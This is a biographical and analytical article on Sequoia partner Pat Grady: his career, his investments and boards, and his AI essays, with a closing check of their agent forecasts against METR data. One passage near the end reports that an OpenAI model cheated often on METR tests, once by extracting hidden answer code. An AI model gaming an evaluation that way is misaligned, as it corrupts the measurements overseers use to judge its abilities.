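# Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital: a professional biography

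## Education, first jobs and the path to running growth investing at Sequoia

Pat Grady is an American venture capitalist who leads Sequoia Capital with Alfred Lin. Sequoia is a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young technology companies. Grady joined it in 2007, at about 24, and took charge of its investing in more mature startups in 2015. When he and Lin took over in November 2025, Sequoia managed more than $50 billion with a little over 20 investors, according to the *Fortune* article *Meet Sequoia Capital's new stewards* (Garfinkle, 2025). Grady has backed business-software makers such as ServiceNow and Snowflake, as well as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

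### How a venture firm works

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. The institutions that supply the money are its limited partners. At Sequoia most of them are nonprofits, and Grady named the Ford Foundation, the Mayo Clinic and Boston College in *Meet Pat*, an interview on the firm's website. The general partners, who are the firm's senior members, put the money into a fund, buy stakes in a few dozen companies and share in the profits. They often wait ten years for a company to list its shares on a stock exchange or for another company to buy it.

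Most of those stakes do badly, and the firm plans for that. In a podcast interview, Uncapped with Jack Altman's *Pat Grady & Alfred Lin from Sequoia* (2025), Grady and Lin said that a fund makes 45 to 55 investments. About six have to return at least ten times the money, and three of those need to gain $100 million or even $1 billion each. Sequoia's best fund, Venture 12, gained a billion dollars each from Airbnb, Dropbox and Unity, yet the firm still wrote off roughly half of the fund's investments. Since a failed investment can lose only what the firm put in, missing a company like Airbnb costs far more than backing one that fails.

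Firms divide the work by the age of the company. Early-stage investors back a company while its product is still unproven, so they are mostly judging the founders. Growth-stage investors, such as Grady, back a company that already has customers and revenue and needs money to expand. They have more evidence to judge it by, because they can study its accounts and call its customers, and other investors have already chosen it. They also pay a higher price. An investor at either stage can lead an investment with or without taking a seat on the company's board of directors.

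At Sequoia, a partner who wants to invest writes a memo, and the partners vote on a scale from zero to ten, with no fives allowed so that everyone has to take a side. Grady told Uncapped with Jack Altman that the firm has recorded every vote for more than a decade, and that strong conviction has a bearing on how an investment turns out but agreement among the partners does not. By his account, three nines and three ones are a better sign than six sixes. Sequoia has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check the finding, though it fits a business in which a handful of investments earn nearly all the money.

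Sequoia's leader is called the steward, and Grady resists the comparison with a chief executive. He argued in the interview that an ordinary company wants to deliver the same product at the same quality every time, so it makes sense for someone at the top to push decisions down. Sequoia is looking for the two, three or four exceptional companies of a given year, and he thinks the people who can find them do not work well when told what to do. The firm sets a framework and lets partners decide how to spend their working days. On the growth team, colleagues rate each other every June on four values (one is "aggressive but humble") and every December on five skills: finding companies, choosing among them, persuading founders to take Sequoia's money, helping to build the business, and eventually turning the shares into cash. Grady was a month into the job and describing an ideal. He said that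 he and Lin wanted to get back to doing very little administration, which suggests that the post had come to involve a lot of it.

Don Valentine founded Sequoia, and by Garfinkle's count its leadership has passed to a new generation five times in 53 years. Two people have usually shared the leadership. Grady and Lin succeeded Roelof Botha, who had led the firm for nearly a decade, the last three years alone. When Grady spoke of the legacy he was taking on, he also named two older partners, Doug Leone and Jim Goetz. Leone mattered most to Grady's career, because Grady learned the trade working beside him.

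### Wyoming and Boston College

Grady grew up in the Powder River Basin, a coal-mining region of Wyoming. In *Pat Grady*, his profile on Sequoia Capital's website, he recalls working construction in high school, laying roof shingles for $9 an hour in 110-degree heat, and says studying for exams was paradise by comparison.

Grady received two separate awards with nearly the same name at the end of his school years. Presidential Scholars' *Pat Grady (2000, WY)* lists him as a 2000 US Presidential Scholar from Wyoming, a national honour for graduating high-school students from every state. The same short biography says he attended Boston College, a Jesuit university in Massachusetts, on a Presidential Scholarship. Boston College runs that programme itself and picks its own scholars. Coopwood (2024), in *The GPSP Selection Process at a Glance*, a student's account in the programme's newsletter,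 describes a campus lecture room full of candidates who had come for the selection.

Grady graduated from Boston College in 2004, according to the university's list of trustees for 2026–2027, with a Bachelor of Science degree, according to his speaker's biography in Upfront Summit's *Adapting to Change in Venture Capital and AI*. He has been a trustee since at least 2022–2023. Boston College is one of Sequoia's limited partners, and profits from the firm's investments helped pay his tuition, though he did not know this as a student.

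### Summit Partners and selling by telephone

After graduating, Grady worked in Boston for Summit Partners, a firm that invests in established private companies. A third-party CV, me.sh's *Patrick Grady*, dates the job from July 2004 to February 2007. Other profiles round this up to three years, the usual length of an associate's term there. Summit had more than 40 associates at the time, and about a third of them left each year when their terms ended.

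Much of an associate's work was phoning the founders of private companies, which investors call sourcing. Private companies do not have to publish their accounts, and in the mid-2000s there was little online about most small software companies, so associates had to ask founders whether their companies were growing. They worked through a list of companies, tried to get past the founder's assistant, and hoped for a conversation good enough to justify a meeting with somebody senior.

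Grady describes his first job after college as "inside sales" and says he made 50 dials a day and had 200 conversations a month. At 21 working days a month, that is 1,050 dials, about one in five of which reached somebody, or nine or ten conversations a day. Some retellings inflate this. The full title of *The Cold Call That Built a Career* (2025), an online profile, includes "50 Conversations Per Day", which would be more than a thousand a month, though the article itself gives Grady's figures.

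Summit ranked its associates on these numbers, and anyone could press a button to see the standings. Grady writes that he nearly killed himself trying to be on top every day. He told Uncapped with Jack Altman that a fiercely competitive 21-year-old, "as I was", who was not in first place would ring three founders who were certain to pick up, even though he was never going to invest in their companies, to raise his count. So some of the 200 conversations a month may have had no purpose except the ranking. In his interview for Sequoia Capital, Grady said he was at the office 18 hours a day in that first job and had approached it like a good student who believes a perfect score is possible.

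Grady speaks more warmly of his boss, John Carroll, whom he considers probably the best investor at Summit. In Grady's first months, a colleague tried to take credit for something Grady had done, and Grady asked Carroll whether to fight for it. Carroll said he had always taken the highest moral road open to him and had never regretted it. Grady told the investing podcast Invest Like the Best in 2024 that he let the matter go.

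### Sequoia, 2007 to 2015

On Monday 7 March 2022, Grady posted on X that the previous Saturday had been his fifteenth anniversary at Sequoia, which implies that he started on 5 March 2007. The source for the post is a third-party copy of his account, SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Pat Grady's profile on X*.

Grady joined Sequoia in a junior post, although the firm describes him as a partner "since 2007". That description is accurate only if "partner" covers everyone on the investment team. Buyouts' *Sequoia continues Summit poaching*, a trade-press report written when the firm hired him, called him the third "low-ranking" Summit employee to move to Sequoia in nine months and described the new hires as junior talent. Grady was to cover software and services companies for the growth fund directed by Scott Carter, one of the other two. Grady's own recollection also fits a junior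 role, since he says his task was to find companies interesting enough to take Leone to meet. It is unclear when he became a partner with a senior say in investments.

The growth business Grady joined was small compared with what Sequoia manages today. Buyouts traced its start to a $350 million fund raised in 1999. The latest fund at the time, Sequoia Capital Growth Fund III, had about $860 million and could invest in both listed and private companies. Sequoia was hiring people in their twenties from firms that specialised in later-stage deals. Grady, an associate with nearly three years of phone work at Summit, was an obvious candidate.

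He went on telephoning. The same X account carries his log of attempts, from 2008, to reach Fred Luddy, the founder of ServiceNow. He left three messages with an assistant and three voicemails, and sent five emails, before the first reply. Grady posted the log to counter a story his partners liked to tell, in which a brilliant theory about software had led the firm to Luddy. His own explanation was that "My job was to find companies". The log suggests that persistence mattered, but Luddy remembers it a little differently. In Sequoia Capital's *ServiceNow*, he recalls endless calls from other investment firms and says that a thought-provoking email made him want to meet Sequoia. Both accounts can be true, since the last three attempts before the reply were emails.

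Grady and Leone went to hundreds of meetings together in the first couple of years. Grady had heard that Leone was the greatest salesman he would ever meet and expected a performance, but he was struck by how little Leone concealed. If a founder was likely to want one price and Sequoia wanted to pay half of it, Leone would say so, propose three-quarters, and settle the matter in about thirty seconds. He could also describe a company back to its founder in a way that made the founder desperate to work with him. Grady needed his own version of this, because most of the founders he met had spent 20 years in business software and saw him, he told Invest Like the Best, as "a kid" with a nice business card. He would admit that he didn't know much about their market, then offer a guess at what the company could become, based on its website, customers and competitors, and this was usually enough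 for them to hear him out.

His judgement of companies developed less smoothly. He told Sequoia Capital that new investors know they know nothing for the first couple of years, and that the danger comes when they start to think they know a few things. He admits that Sequoia missed some outstanding companies because he felt sure they would never be great. He estimates that it took about five years to see that what one successful company did is no guide to the next.

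By the end of 2014, Sequoia had invested in nine of the companies now listed on Grady's profile on its website. Sequoia classifies five of the nine as early-stage when it first invested, so his early work at the firm extended beyond growth investing.

In 2015 he moved up to lead growth investing. He may not have led it alone, though most profiles suggest he did. Garfinkle writes that he has "steered" the practice since that year, which doesn't rule out a co-leader. The episode notes to *Sequoia's Pat Grady on What Sequoia Is Focused On Today* (2019), from 20VC, another investing podcast, describe him as co-leading the growth team. His biography for Upfront Summit calls him the team's co-captain, and it must date from 2024 or later because it includes a company Sequoia first backed that year. On this evidence he shared the job for at least part of the decade. Neither description names the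 other leader, and he may have begun alone.

Sequoia's growth team measures itself as a group rather than using Summit's system. It tracks a list of 30 or 40 rival investors, and if one of them backs a company, Sequoia should at least have looked at it first. It manages this about 70 percent of the time. Grady thinks that is roughly right, since chasing the rest would mean taking meetings just to have taken them. He keeps no individual call counts because of how he himself behaved at Summit. Phone calls also matter less now. Grady told Uncapped with Jack Altman that looking up a company in Sequoia's database brings up more than the firm knew when it made a final decision 15 years ago. He wants young investors to spend 15 minutes there before they ask a founder for 30.

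## Investments and board seats, from business software to AI companies

Sequoia Capital lists 34 companies on Grady's page of its website, with the year it first invested in each and how mature the company was then. Twenty are current investments. Sequoia calls the other 14 "enduring companies"; ten went public and four were acquired. The page omits what the firm paid, which partner led each deal and who joined the board, so those details have to come from securities filings, company announcements and the press. The table shows the full list as of December 2026.

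| First investment | Seed or early stage | Growth stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2014 | Jive Software (2007), OpenDNS (2009), Sunrun (2010), HubSpot (2011), Qualtrics (2012) | ServiceNow (2009), Medallia (2011), Okta (2012), Sumo Logic (2014) |
| 2015–2022 | Neeva (2019), Watershed (2020), Gather (2021) | Zoom (2016), Drift (2017), Amplitude (2018), Snowflake (2018), Attentive (2019), Cribl (2020), Pilot (2020), Notion (2021), OpenAI (2021), Hugging Face (2022) |
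| 2023–2026 | Day.ai (2023), Harvey (2023), Agency (2024), Blockit AI (2024), OpenEvidence (2024), Paid (2025), Trajectory (2026) | Grow Therapy (2024), Odoo (2024), Rogo (2025), Chai Discovery (2026), Instinct (2026) |

The term "growth investor" best described Grady in the middle of his career, from 2015, when he moved up to lead growth investing, to 2022. Ten of the 13 companies he invested in during those years were at the growth stage. Since 2023, seven of the 12 have been at the early stage or the seed stage, when a company raises its first outside money. All seven are AI companies.

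### ServiceNow and the software years

Until about 2021, Grady mostly backed companies that sell software to other businesses. They included ServiceNow (IT management), HubSpot (marketing), Okta (control over who can log in to what), Zoom (video calls) and Snowflake (data storage and analysis), all of which have gone public.

In late 2009, ServiceNow had 133 employees, had been generating cash for 30 months and was doubling its revenue every year, according to Xconomy's *Sequoia Investment in San Diego’s Service-Now.com Provides a Big Holiday Payout*. It did not need Sequoia's money. Andy Chedrick, the chief financial officer, said the whole planned investment of $66.1 million was a chance for founders and staff to sell some of their shares to Sequoia. The company had raised $41.4 million of it when it filed with the regulator. According to the filing, $37.6 million went to buy back shares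 from Chedrick and Fred Luddy, the founder. Chedrick would not comment on that figure.

After Grady's calls and emails secured a meeting, Leone asked Luddy what valuation (the price an investment puts on the whole company) he wanted and agreed to it with "zero negotiations", according to Sequoia Capital. Leone took the board seat, and Sequoia named him and Grady as the partners overseeing the investment.

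Leone and Grady made their main contribution afterwards, by helping ServiceNow change chief executives. The company was 70 percent ahead of plan at the first board meeting and reported another huge quarter at the second, but they saw from the operating figures that the organisation could not keep up with its sales. They introduced Luddy to senior people at Bay Area companies such as Google and Network Appliance to show him what running a large company involved. Luddy, a programmer, decided he did not want the job, so he and Leone recruited Frank Slootman as chief executive. Luddy became chief product officer in 2011.

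ServiceNow went public in June 2012 at $18 a share, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented it. *SEC Form 3* (FinancialReports, 2012), Leone's disclosure as a director, shows that Sequoia funds held preferred stock convertible into about 23.9 million shares, worth roughly $430 million at that price. If all of that stock came from the 2009 deal, and Sequoia spent the full $66.1 million, its stake was worth about six and a half times what it had paid two and a half years earlier.

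Grady appears to have found ServiceNow and worked on the investment with Leone. Garfinkle credits him with leading the deal, which seems generous because Grady was in his third year at the firm, and Leone agreed the price and sat on the board.

Garfinkle also credits Grady with leading the Zoom and Snowflake deals. PitchBook (2019) records a $115 million round for Zoom in January 2017, at a $1 billion valuation. Sequoia probably joined that round, although it dates its first investment in Zoom to 2016. Sequoia's growth fund owned 8.4 percent of Snowflake just before the company went public in 2020, according to CRN's *Snowflake’s IPO*. Slootman was Snowflake's chief executive by then.

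### OpenAI and the turn to AI

Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Garfinkle writes that Grady and Alfred Lin both led the firm's investments in the company. The price Sequoia paid in 2021 is uncertain. TenderOffer.co's *OpenAI doubled since 2021* (2023), an automated summary of press reports, puts OpenAI's valuation at about $14 billion in a 2021 tender offer, where existing shareholders can sell their shares, but does not name the buyers. By March 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, according to Allocations' *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, a page from a company that sells services to investors. If Sequoia bought at around $14 billion, OpenAI's valuation had risen about sixtyfold by then, though the gain on each share would be smaller because OpenAI has issued new shares to later investors. Sequoia invested in OpenAI again in 2026, when it also backed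 OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

OpenAI was an exception in Grady's portfolio for a while. Hugging Face, an online library of open-source AI models and tools, followed in 2022, and most of his other AI investments came later. In April 2024, Sequoia Capital's page on Grady listed ten current companies, and only OpenAI, Hugging Face and Harvey were AI companies. All ten are still there, and Sequoia has added ten more, nine of them in AI. Of the 20 current investments, 12 date from 2023 or later, and all of those are in AI except Grow Therapy, which provides mental health care, and Odoo, which makes business applications.

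The page does not always list new investments promptly. Day.ai, which Sequoia first backed in 2023, was not on the April 2024 version, so the current version may be missing some of Grady's 2026 investments.

Most of the new companies belong to what investors call the application layer. They build products for particular users on top of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop. Rogo serves bankers and investors, and Chai Discovery serves drug companies. Blockit schedules meetings, and Instinct makes a personal assistant. Trajectory is an exception because it sells a tool that lets customers train their own models. Grady uses several of these companies as examples in his essays.

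### Harvey

Harvey sells AI tools that help lawyers research cases, analyse contracts and draft documents. Winston Weinberg, who had been a first-year associate at a Los Angeles law firm, and Gabe Pereyra, a former researcher at DeepMind and Meta, started it in 2022. In April 2023, when the product was still available only by invitation, Harvey (2023) announced a $21 million Series A led by Sequoia. A Series A is usually a startup's first large round of venture funding. Grady and his colleague Charlie Curnin wrote Sequoia's announcement, *Partnering with Harvey*, according to LawNext's *Harvey AI Raises $21M in a Series A Round Led by Sequoia* (2023). They described law as an ideal market for language models because lawyers take in text and produce text. They expected Harvey to expand from law to other professional services and eventually to all knowledge work.

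Many critics dismissed companies like Harvey as "GPT wrappers", products with no AI model of their own, and thought they would not last. Goldman (2025), in *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round*, quotes Grady's reply: "We have been delighted to let that narrative persist." He added that Sequoia had been "loading up on application companies". Sequoia presumably welcomed the narrative because it kept other bidders away.

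Wachtell Lipton's *Harvey in its Series B financing* gives the legal AI startup's valuation as $715 million in December 2023. The investor Elad Gil and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins led that round, and Sequoia joined it. The valuation reached $1.5 billion in July 2024. Sequoia led the next round in February 2025, which raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation. By December 2025 Harvey was valued at $8 billion, and in March 2026 Sequoia and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $200 million round at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). In Harvey's announcement of that round, Grady said it was rare for Sequoia to co-lead three rounds in the same company.

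Harvey (2026) announced its latest valuation, $15.5 billion, on 9 September, along with $550 million in new funding. Diffusion and Lightspeed led the round, and Sequoia took part.

Revenue has grown faster than the valuation. In February 2025 Harvey had just over $50 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, so investors were paying about 60 times revenue. By September 2026 the figure had passed $400 million, according to a post by Weinberg reported in LawNext's *Harvey Raises Another $550M at a $15.5B Valuation* (2026). The valuation was then about 39 times revenue, still very high. So far the critics have been wrong about Harvey, though it partly addressed their objection shortly before the September round by introducing its first model, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) that Harvey trained further. The larger prediction in Sequoia's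 2023 announcement has not come true yet, since Harvey's customers are still mainly law firms and companies' legal departments.

Grady's role in the Harvey investment is better documented than his role in the ServiceNow one. Garfinkle says Grady led the deal, and he also co-wrote the announcement and joined the board. When Goldman asked why Sequoia had invested again, Grady talked mostly about Weinberg, who he thought had grown from a founder into a chief executive. Sequoia's gain will remain unrealized until Harvey goes public or is sold.

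### OpenEvidence and the meaning of "early"

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions from published research. Sequoia Capital led its Series A and was its first institutional investor, and Grady wrote the announcement. Sequoia invested $75 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to Health Tech World's *OpenEvidence doubles valuation to US$12bn after funding* (2026). OpenEvidence raised $250 million at a $12 billion valuation in January 2026, according to *OpenEvidence Raises $250 Million Series D* (2026) by Cooley, the company's law firm. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Byers Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led another $250 million round in September 2026 at a $15 billion valuation.

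Sequoia classes OpenEvidence as an early-stage investment, but it put more money into the company than it had planned to spend on ServiceNow, which it classes as growth. Sequoia seems to base these labels more on the name of the round than on the amount invested. Day.ai, Agency, Blockit AI and Paid are better evidence that Grady has moved beyond growth investing, because Sequoia backed all four at the seed stage or earlier.

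He still pursues mature companies too. Sequoia passed on the AI chip startup Etched in 2023, when its founders were Harvard students raising their first round, but tried to win them over when they raised their Series C. Grady, Leone and fellow partner Sonya Huang flew with one of the founders as part of what The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* calls a "charm offensive".

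### Board seats

Online profiles of Grady often wrongly list his investments as board seats. The me.sh profile, for example, lists board seats at Zoom, Snowflake, Hugging Face and Notion.

Carl Eschenbach, rather than Grady, sat on the boards of Zoom and Snowflake. PitchBook's summary of Zoom at the time it went public lists Eschenbach as Sequoia's representative, and Snowflake (2023) thanked him for four years on its board when he left to help run the software company Workday. While Grady was a director of Embark, its investor website described Zoom, Snowflake, ServiceNow and HubSpot only as companies he had "worked with".

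The evidence that Grady has no board seat at OpenAI, Hugging Face or Notion is less direct. In 2025 Amplitude, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, told its shareholders which other boards he sat on. According to Fintool, a site that summarises company filings, the private companies on that list were Attentive, Cribl, Pilot, Watershed and Harvey, so none of the three was included. Draftboard, a networking site, also treats the three as investments without board seats. It says Grady has a seat at OpenEvidence, which was not on Amplitude's list. He may have joined later, or Draftboard may be wrong.

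The dates in the next table come mainly from Fintool and Okta's *2022 Proxy Statement*, a shareholder document that describes each director's background.

| Company | Grady's time as a director | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prosper Marketplace (loans between individuals) | January 2013 to May 2020 | Not on Sequoia's page |
| Okta | May 2014 to June 2023 | Public |
| Embark Trucks | May 2018 to August 2023 | Sold for about $71 million |
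| Amplitude | Since November 2018 | Public |
| Drift | Dates unclear | Acquired |
| Namely | Dates unclear | Not on Sequoia's page |
| Attentive, Cribl, Pilot, Watershed, Harvey | On the board in 2025 | Private |

A board seat takes a good deal of time. Okta's board met nine times in the year to January 2022, and its audit committee met eight times. Grady was one of the committee's three members by the end of that year. Okta's *Proxy Statement and Annual Report* (2023) announced that he would not stand for another term.

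He has stayed on the board of Amplitude, which has done less well. The company nominated him for a term running to 2029 (Amplitude, 2026), and its *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) records his yearly grant of director's shares on 9 June 2026. Amplitude was worth about $1.1 billion in mid-2026, and its shares had fallen 44 percent in a year, according to the market figures shown with Boardroom Alpha's *Amplitude Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025).

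### Embark Trucks, Neeva and Gather

The clearest failure on Grady's record is Embark, which developed software for self-driving trucks. He joined its board in May 2018, and in April 2019 Sequoia Capital named it as one of four companies he worked with, alongside Zoom, Okta and Drift. Embark went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company. The deal valued it at nearly $5.2 billion, according to Choi's *Embark Trucks acquired by Applied Intuition for $71 million*. Sequoia invested more money at that point, and Winston & Strawn's *Northern Genesis Acquisition Corp. II Announces Business Combination with Embark Truck Inc* lists the firm among the main investors in a $200 million share sale accompanying the merger.

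Less than two years later, Embark was close to shutting down. In March 2023, news broke that it was laying off about 70 percent of its staff (Truckinginfo, *Applied Intuition Acquires Embark Technology*). Applied Intuition, which makes software for developers of self-driving vehicles, completed its purchase of Embark on 2 August for about $71 million, or 1.4 percent of the 2021 valuation (Applied Intuition, 2023). Grady served on Embark's board from before the listing until the sale. The size of Sequoia's loss is not public.

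Embark does not appear on Grady's page today and was already missing in April 2024, although his speaker's biography for Upfront Summit still includes it. Prosper, Namely and the database company MarkLogic are missing too. Sequoia may have its own reasons for each omission, but together they make Grady's record look better. All 14 past investments on the page ended in a stock market listing or a sale, whereas Sequoia wrote off about half the investments in even its best fund. Growth-stage companies fail less often than young ones, so Grady's true success rate is probably above half, but it can't be calculated from this list.

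Sequoia backed Neeva, which built a search engine without advertising, at an early stage in 2019. Neeva's sale to Snowflake in 2023 was a disappointment, though the page marks the company simply as "acquired". Sequoia invested in Gather, which hosts virtual offices and social spaces, in 2021, during the pandemic. It still lists Gather as a current, growth-stage company but gives no valuation, so it is unclear whether the stake has gained or lost value.

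## Essays, conference talks and the Training Data podcast

Grady has set out his views on AI mainly in four essays written with Sonya Huang, a fellow partner, and published on Sequoia's website between September 2022 and January 2026. The essays are partly advertising, and the first two end by inviting founders to email the pair. They also contain predictions, some of which Grady and Huang have since reviewed in writing.

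### The 2022 and 2023 essays

Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI: A Creative New World* in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. Grady and Huang wrote that companies had so far used AI mostly for analysis, such as spotting fraud or predicting delivery times. They expected newer models, which could produce text, code and images, to lead to a burst of new products like the one that followed the iPhone.

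They roughly estimated that AI could generate trillions of dollars of value by making the billions of people who do knowledge and creative work at least 10 percent more efficient. They gave no source for the 10 percent. They also hoped AI would push the cost of knowledge work towards zero, in which case much of the value would go to customers as lower prices rather than to the companies Sequoia backs.

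Grady and Sonya Huang wrote the essay, according to *Sequoia Capital’s Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI*, NVIDIA's notes to a podcast about it. They credited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with writing whole sentences and paragraphs and with getting them past writer's block. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI the year before. The essay mentions "a number of investments" in the field without naming any.

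A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two*, the pair reviewed their earlier predictions. They had expected code as good as an intern's, Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech to take nearly a decade, and now thought that timeline was far too slow. They had not foreseen that a shortage of Nvidia's chips would hold companies back more than a shortage of customers, or that Google and Adobe would respond so quickly.

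Two of the mistakes matter more to an investor. In 2022 Grady and Huang had argued that data would protect a good AI product, because more users would supply more data, which would improve the model and attract more users. By 2023 they thought the next foundation models might wipe out that advantage, and that customers' working habits and networks of users would be more lasting advantages. They had also expected that some companies would develop models and others would build products on them, but the most successful early products came from companies that did both.

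The list of things they got right is less rigorous. It includes "Generative AI is a thing" and the public fight over copyright and ethics, although the 2022 essay had said only that such questions were unresolved.

*Act Two* discusses the products' weaknesses more openly. On a typical day, only 14 percent of the median generative AI app's monthly users opened it, compared with 60 to 65 percent for the best consumer companies and 85 percent for WhatsApp. Grady and Huang concluded that many AI companies had neither a product people needed nor a lasting advantage. They expected the next group of companies to start from a customer's problem, and cited Harvey, which Sequoia had backed that year, as one example.

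Grady's recorded remarks on AI risk and regulation are brief. According to NVIDIA, he and Huang discussed biased or harmful outputs and the need for responsible use and regulation. In *Act Two*, they called Europe's proposed rules "heavy-handed".

### Reasoning models and the market for services

Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* followed in the autumn of 2024. The same pair almost certainly wrote it, since it refers to the 2022 essay as "our essay" and the 2026 essay refers to an earlier one on reasoning as its writers' own work. It was prompted by OpenAI's o1, a model that spends extra computing time working through a question before it answers, and does better the more time it gets.

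Grady and Huang explained this by comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo looked ahead through many possible continuations of a game, scored them and chose the best. This method is hard to use where results are hard to score. A game of Go has a winner, and code can be run to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for the first draft of an essay or a travel itinerary. They wrote that this was why o1 was strong in mathematics and programming and weaker in open-ended work.

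The essay's commercial argument was that AI companies would sell finished work. Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, charges for each problem it resolves, whereas older software companies charge for each user. If software does the job itself, its maker can compete for the money businesses spend on services. The essay put that market in the trillions of dollars, compared with $350 billion for the move to cloud software.

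They also changed their minds about established software companies. Sequoia's limited partners had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud companies it already owned. The first answer was a strong no, because incumbents could use the same foundation models as startups and already had the customers. By the time of the essay they were "no longer so sure". Their main example was Day.ai, which generates a company's customer records from its email and calendar. This is thin evidence, because Day.ai was a single young product that Sequoia had backed, but reopening the question was reasonable.

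They preferred to invest in applications. They called infrastructure a "terrible place for venture capitalists" and thought scientific glamour was skewing the judgement of investors in models. Grady had said something similar that summer in Newcomer's *Lessons from Past Technology Waves* (2024), where he compared foundation models to databases and suggested that they would not be very profitable in themselves. His example was MongoDB, a very good database company worth only billions of dollars. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 makes the comparison look like a poor guide to what a foundation model company can be worth, though he could still be right about profits.

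### "2026: This is AGI"

The fourth essay, *2026: This is AGI*, appeared in January 2026, and Sequoia Capital's homepage credits it to Grady and Huang. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some had told Grady and Huang only that they would know it when they saw it. The essay proposed defining it as "the ability to figure things out".

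Grady and Huang reasoned that a capable person has some background knowledge, can reason about it, and can keep trying until something works. AI models got the knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn from an enormous amount of text, and ChatGPT showed the result to the public in 2022. The o1 model added reasoning at the time of use in late 2024. Long-horizon agents, which work on a task for a long stretch and correct their own mistakes, added the ability to keep trying. Grady and Huang thought that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and its rivals had gained this ability in the few weeks before the two wrote. They concluded that AGI had arrived because AI now had all three.

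Developers can keep an agent on course in two ways. They can train the model to stay focused, which is mostly the work of the big AI labs, or they can build a harness, which is software around the model that makes up for its weaknesses, for instance by passing on notes when its memory fills up. The authors saw building harnesses as the application companies' job, so their account of AGI leaves those companies plenty to do.

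They give the example of a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks, checks who has an engaged following on Twitter, and after 31 minutes has one candidate and a draft email. The example seems invented, and they do not say that any agent did this.

Grady and Huang claimed no technical authority, writing, "We are investors." They called their definition functional, for people who want something done and care less about how it gets done. They acknowledged that agents still make things up, lose track and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction.

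The main objection is that the definition does not specify what an AI must figure out or how often it must succeed. Coding agents were the only existing example the authors offered as proof, and their own 2024 essay had explained why programming is unusually favourable for AI. Even with the disclaimer that the definition is not technical, "AGI is here, now" is a factual claim, and the word "general" has to be justified with evidence from other kinds of work.

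The authors' test, borrowed from the investor Sarah Guo, was whether you can hire an agent. They gave examples from nine fields, including OpenEvidence as a medical specialist, Harvey as a junior lawyer and Day AI as sales staff. All three companies are in Grady's portfolio, as is OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 they listed as an AI researcher. They did not say which of the companies they had invested in. Sequoia stands to gain if readers accept the examples, though that does not make them wrong.

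Epoch AI, a research group, has since tried something close to the hiring test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch's own work met its standard for an employee. These were general models, so the result provides little evidence about a specialised product like Harvey. It counts against the essay's statement that readers could already "hire" GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini, because even the two models in the paper's title, which are much newer than those available in January, fell short.

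### Checking the agent forecast

Grady and Huang based their forecast on figures from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend, they predicted that agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. They estimated that in January 2026 agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes.

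The table repeats the calculation from that starting point, counting a day as eight hours and a year as 2,000 hours. The last column uses a faster rate from METR (2026), which on 29 January revised its estimate of the doubling time to 131 days for models released since 2023.

| Length of task for a human expert | Essay's forecast | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
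| A day | 2028 | May 2028 | June 2027 |
| A year | 2034 | Early 2033 | Spring 2030 |
| A century | 2037 | Late 2036 | September 2032 |

At the growth rate the essay assumes, its date for the year-long task is about a year too late, and its other dates are close. The choice of growth rate matters far more. The seven-month doubling time is METR's average since 2019, but for models released since 2024 it was only 89 days.

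Measurements from 2026 favour the faster rates. METR estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed 50% of the time, and the shorter length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. The 80% figure is closer to what most people mean by "reliably". *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's compilation of METR's data, lists it as 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so 30 minutes was a cautious starting point. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours in April 2026, which at the essay's pace would have taken until the summer of 2027. METR's margin of error is wide, but even its lower limit of 1.6 hours would have taken until about January 2027 at that pace.

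Whether agents can already handle a full day's work depends on the success rate required. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. At 80%, no model in Metavert's table has reached eight hours, but the table lacks the newest models because METR's tests stopped producing clear results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the 50% estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

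The trend seems more reliable than any single model's figure. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower each model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, an error that size would shift a forecast by only about five months.

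So the forecast looks too slow for software, but extending it to other jobs is harder to justify. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software, machine-learning or cybersecurity work that a computer can score. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour result does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, let alone automate all jobs.

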